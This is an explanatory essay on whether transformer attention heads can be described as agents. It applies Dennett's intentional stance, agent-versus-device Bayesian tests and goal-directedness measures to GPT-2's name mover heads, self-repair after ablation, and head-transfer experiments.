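Some of the disagreement may be about words. Millière and Buckner point out that authors use psychological terms such as "reasoning" in different senses. On demanding accounts, people reason only if they take their premises to support their conclusion, while other accounts require only the right kind of computation. "Attention" is ambiguous in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues agree that transformers select information and that their mechanism differs from the brain's, but they disagree about which of these facts matters more for the comparison.

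Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict the next token can only predict tokens. It would be a similar mistake to argue that a model can't attend because its heads only compute weighted sums, since a description of the parts doesn't settle what they do together.

The name "attention head" is not evidence that a model attends as people do. *Is GPT-4 conscious?* (2024) claims that GPT-4 attends "as ably as humans do", partly because its heads select sections of a prompt. It also says that GPT-3's 96 heads let it attend to 96 parts of its environment at once. But the number of heads doesn't measure how many things a model attends to, because one head can spread its weight over many tokens, and many heads can give most of their weight to the same attention sink.

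Normandale and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a model as a whole represents its own attention. Researchers would look for an internal variable that seems to represent the model's attention, change it, and check whether the model's priorities and its reports about itself both change as predicted. If both did, this would be evidence that the model as a whole monitors itself, because its reports would depend on information about its own processing.

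## Tests of describing heads as agents

When a researcher writes that a head "looks for a name", the sentence can be shorthand, a claim about function or a claim about agency.

As shorthand, "the head looks for names" means only that the head's query gives names high scores. If most of the attention weight goes to names, the sentence is true, and "has a large dot product with" could replace "looks for" without changing the meaning.

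Calling an effect a head's function adds the claim that training kept the head because that effect lowered the loss. Similarly, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection kept hearts for pumping. A head may have other effects on a researcher's test prompts that never helped in training. It can also fail at its function. For example, a head that normally copies the right name may copy the wrong one from an unusual sentence. Researchers can test a claim about function by measuring the effect on text like the training data, ideally at several points during training.

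If the head were an agent, it would adapt its methods to its goal. If its usual method of getting the right name into the answer stopped working, it would use another method. It would also stop copying names wherever copying defeated the goal.

Published descriptions often don't make clear which of these is meant. Zheng and colleagues compare heads to steps in human thinking, the last of which connects "knowing" to "saying". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* refers to the "decision-making processes" of neural mechanisms. *Cognitive Mirrors* uses probes to link heads to functions such as retrieval and logical reasoning, and calls them "cognitive heads". Removing these heads worsens models' reasoning and strengthening them improves it, which is evidence that the heads have these functions but not that they are agents.

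*Causal Head Gating* describes the same kind of evidence without mental vocabulary. It learns a gate for each head that can reduce the head's output, and it classifies the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a task.

Even saying that a head's output "represents" something needn't imply that the head has goals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A head's output could meet this definition even if the head has no goals.

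### The circuit behind "gave a drink to"

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small are a good test case because researchers know a lot about what they receive and what they write. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published an account of how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which do the main work in three steps:

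1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before, some by attending to the first "John" and others by induction.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads collect this information and write it into the residual stream, where it changes the name movers' queries so that "John" gets less weight.
3. The name movers then give most of their weight to "Mary" and copy it.

When Wang and colleagues changed the inhibition heads' output, some of the name movers' attention weight moved from "Mary" to "John". A short rule therefore covers most of what a name mover does in these sentences: attend to the name that no earlier head has marked as repeated, and copy it. A description of the head as an agent has to correctly predict something that this rule predicts incorrectly.

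### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that describing a system as an agent is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. In what he calls the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever those make reasonable.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground is no use, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and that description doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but its mechanical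 description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

The rule about unmarked names is also short, so a head can be described briefly without reading out its matrices or giving it a goal. This makes a head less like AlphaGo's network than it might seem from the 196,608 numbers in the four matrices of a head in GPT-2 small. Dennett called predicting a thing from what it is designed to do the design stance. Orseau and colleagues leave this stance out of their comparison, but for a head, it provides the description that a goal has to improve on.

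### Comparing an agent with a device

To turn Dennett's idea into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues compare two models of a system's behaviour. The device model maps inputs directly to outputs. The agent model has a goal and mostly takes the best available step towards it, with some errors. If both models start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

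The test system was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model described the triangle as choosing its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent model described it as heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent model explained its path about 940 times as well as the device model. The agent model also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

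In another run, the triangle followed the walls. The device model easily beat the agent model with a rule that amounts to "when there is a wall in front, turn", though an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls. This is a useful warning that behaviour can look purposeful without being so. The result is less decisive than it appears, however, because the agent model's possible goals were limited to the four balloons and didn't include avoiding walls.

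For a name mover, the device model could be the rule about unmarked names, and the agent model could be that the head favours whichever name makes the final answer correct. In ordinary sentences the unmarked name is the correct one, so both models fit equally well and the probability of agency stays at 0.5, however many such sentences the researcher adds.

To distinguish the device model from the agent model, a researcher could alter the inhibition heads' output in ten sentences so that it marks the correct name instead. Suppose each model assumes a 10 per cent error rate, and the name mover follows the marks in nine sentences. The probability of this result is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039, under the device model and 0.1⁹ × 0.9, or 0.0000000009, under the agent model. The probability of agency falls to about 2 in 100 million. If the head instead chose the correct name in nine of the ten sentences,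 the two models' probabilities would be swapped. Even then, the researcher would have to check whether a slightly longer rule explains the result, such as one in which the head also detects repeated names itself.

### Changing what the head's output does

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal criterion by which agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that goes left to get cheese would go right if that led to the cheese instead. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects this criterion with the idea that goal-directed systems should adapt well to unfamiliar settings.

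A researcher could apply the criterion to a name mover by changing the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, so that the direction for "Mary" raises the logit of "John" and vice versa. An agent that aimed to produce "Mary" would then write the direction for "John".

We can predict without running this experiment that a name mover would write the same output as before. Information in a transformer passes from earlier layers to later ones, so a change after the last layer affects neither the head's input nor its matrices. The same is true of every head within one pass through a trained model, so every head fails this version of the test.

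Two variations are less clear-cut. If the researcher retrained the model with the exchanged logits, the head would probably change, but gradient descent would be making the adjustment, so whether it counts depends on whether one regards training as part of the system. The model could also generate "John", process it as input and correct the error in the next sentence, but that would be evidence about the whole model rather than the head.

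A fairer test would put the change in the prompt, where the head can respond to it. For example, the prompt could give an instruction to follow a code that swaps two people's names. If the head wrote whatever the current code required, across many codes and without a separate rule for each, that would give some support to describing it as an agent. The researcher would still have to show that earlier layers hadn't already computed the right name and passed it to the head.

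### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' criterion is yes-or-no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The goal-based model says that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

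e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β is the mouse's competence at getting cheese. Since a goal-directed mouse needn't be a perfect one, the measure uses whatever value of β predicts the mouse best. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, that value is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's actual choices is

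0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0.

For a name mover, the choice could be which of the two names gets more weight, and the goal could be a correct final answer. If the head gives more weight to the correct name in 90 per cent of sentences, and doing so always makes a correct answer more likely, its score is 0.37. The method requires testing the effects of other behaviours, which is easy for a head because a researcher can set the attention weights by hand and run the rest of the model.

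Interpreting the score is harder, partly because it depends on the chosen target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system gets the highest score if the target is its own actions, since one can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it did. A head's goal must therefore concern something later in the model.

A system that reliably prevents an outcome also scores as high as one that reliably achieves it. The heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in these sentences would therefore score as high as the name movers, unless one used the signed version of the measure that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

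The score also doesn't depend on the size of an effect. Multiplying all the benefits of a goal by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so the name mover would get 0.37 even if its choice barely affected the answer. The score would fall to zero only if the effect were exactly zero.

Most importantly for heads, a fixed rule can score as high as a flexible strategy. A name mover that only follows the marks from earlier heads will usually favour the correct name. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour in familiar situations, but they leave this to future work. The score would support describing a head as an agent if it stayed high for the correct answer after a researcher reversed the marks or blocked the usual route.

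They also hope to use the measure on a network's hidden states. Nobody appears to have applied any of these three approaches to a single attention head.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional, holds that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. If this view is right, these methods can rank descriptions of a head but can't show whether it is really an agent.

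Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is one true division and would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By this standard, describing a head as an agent is acceptable if it helps researchers predict the effect of some intervention better than the mechanical and functional descriptions do.

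### Self-repair

Such an effect is most likely to appear after a researcher removes a head. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and expected the model to lose its preference for "Mary" over "John". The difference between the two logits fell by only about 5 per cent, because eight backup heads that had contributed little before now made up much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it looks like an agent finding another way to reach the same goal.

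Only about half of the backup heads behaved much like ordinary name movers. A fixed formula can also produce backup behavior. Suppose a head's score is 3 for the start-of-text marker and 1 for "Mary", but the score for "Mary" would be 3 if no earlier head had already written "Mary" into the residual stream. Ignoring other tokens, the head puts 0.12 of its weight on "Mary". Removing the name movers changes the head's input but not its matrices, and raises the score for "Mary" to 3 and its weight to 0.50.

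In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual questions. When they ablated a whole attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. They estimated that later layers restore about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a common method that trains a model to cope with missing parts by randomly switching off parts of the network. Nothing in the training of these models rewarded replacing a missing layer, so replacing one can't be the function of the parts that did it. The compensation must be a side effect of something that helped when the model was intact.

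Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in several families of models by removing single heads on ordinary text. They found two mechanisms that contribute to it, and neither requires any part of the model to detect a fault.

The final normalisation rescales the last residual-stream vector to a standard length before the model computes the logits. Suppose a head adds 2 in the direction for "Mary", other components add 3 in that direction, and the rest of the vector has length 4 at right angles to it. The whole vector has length √(5² + 4²), or 6.40, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the part for "Mary" 5/6.40, or 0.78. Without the head, the vector has length 5, and the part for "Mary" is 3/5, or 0.60, after rescaling.

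The head's own contribution was 2/6.40, or 0.31, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.18. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 42 per cent of the damage, although it has only divided by a smaller number. In the models that Rushing and Nanda studied, this effect made up for as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. Rescaling magnifies everything left in the vector, including support for wrong answers, so it isn't directed at the right answer.

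They call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Some neurons subtract part of what earlier heads have written. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and a later neuron subtracts half of that, the head's net effect is 1. Removing the head takes away the 2, but the neuron then has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. Half the effect seems to have been repaired, even though the neuron followed the same rule in both cases.

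Copy suppression works in much the same way and contributes to the compensation in the John and Mary sentences. Together, these mechanisms explain a substantial part of self-repair.

The unexplained part could still involve something closer to pursuing a goal. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that each layer slightly improves the model's current prediction. If a head's contribution were missing, later layers would receive a worse prediction and have more to improve. The layers would then work somewhat like a thermostat, which responds to the difference between the current temperature and a target.

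The amount of self-repair after a head is removed can help compare these descriptions. Suppose that removing a head lowers the correct answer's logit by 1 in one sentence and by 4 in another. A system that kept the logit at a target level would restore 1 and 4. A component that always erases half of the signal it receives would appear to restore 0.5 and 2. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is usually incomplete, varies widely between prompts and sometimes overshoots. This counts against both a reliably maintained target and a single fixed proportion. Such variation would be expected if several mechanisms contribute in different amounts.

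The amount of self-repair also depends on how a model is trained. In one experiment, ablation effects were 5 to 23 times as large in networks that received a separate training signal at every layer as in networks with the same architecture and ordinary training. This suggests that self-repair comes largely from how training distributes computation across layers.

Even if some of the compensation serves an end, it is hard to attribute that end to a head. The name mover has been removed, and other heads, neurons and a rescaling step make up for it. Each responds to its own input, and only their combined response looks like a change of means. If anything here is an agent, it is the model or a large part of it.

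### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Researchers also use agency-like words in the labels they give heads. A 2026 preprint tests how much evidence such labels need. Its first version sorted heads under Knowing, Intent and Doing. The later version makes narrower claims, mainly about whether a model relies on a head while processing the prompt or while producing the answer.

A head that held the model's "intent" would presumably carry information about which operation to perform, such as adding or subtracting. The preprint distinguishes four kinds of evidence for this:

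- Necessity: removing the head makes the model worse at the task.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which operation the prompt asks for.
- Repair: after the head has been removed, restoring its original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first operation instead.

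Of the four tests, only the transfer test shows whether the head carries an instruction that works outside its original prompt. A head that merely keeps the text in a usable form could pass the other three.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as whether they are odd or even, the order of dates, and adding hours to a time or subtracting them. The heads had been chosen because removing them did more damage on one kind of prompt than on the others.

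The time problems show why transfer needs a control. L0H0, a head in Qwen's first layer, seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation. Restoring its output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it, while restoring it only at the answer repaired 6 per cent. Inserting its output from a time-addition prompt into a prompt for a different operation raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this result would look like the transfer of an intention to add.

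In the control, both prompts asked for the same operation but differed in other ways, so there was no new operation to transfer. The score still rose by 1.338, slightly more than in the main test. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head's output therefore carried something general about the first prompt, and there was no sign that it carried the operation specifically.

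Other heads moved the score very little, even when restoring them in their own prompt repaired nearly all the damage:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
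| Llama, comparing numbers | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Decodability was no better a guide to what affected the model's answer. In one Llama head, a classifier could identify with 92 per cent accuracy which property of a number the prompt asked about, but moving the outputs of that head and four others chosen for the same task changed the answer in only 1.3 per cent of cases. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in problems such as (a + b) × c, but changing it produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials, whether from addition to subtraction or the reverse.

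These results are good evidence that a head can be necessary, informative and repairable without carrying a portable instruction. They don't rule out such an instruction in these models. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full set of controls, and the experiments mostly moved the outputs of single heads or groups of five.

The tests also lacked a suitable positive control, meaning a case where the instruction is known to be present and the method finds it. The nearest was a function vector, which carries a description of a task. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny network trained to add and subtract, an inserted state overrode the request 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random change, but only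 in one of three training runs. These results don't show that the method could have detected a head whose output overrides an explicit request in a real model.

Sharma and colleagues' results on filter heads are another reason to doubt a broad negative conclusion. Moving these heads' queries overrode an explicit request for a different kind of item, but only when 79 heads were moved together. The transfer tests may therefore have moved too few heads, or moved the heads' outputs when the instruction was in their queries.

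Successful transfer wouldn't establish intent either. A punched card can carry instructions from one loom to another without intending the pattern. Intent would require a head's state to produce different actions in different circumstances, each suited to the same result.
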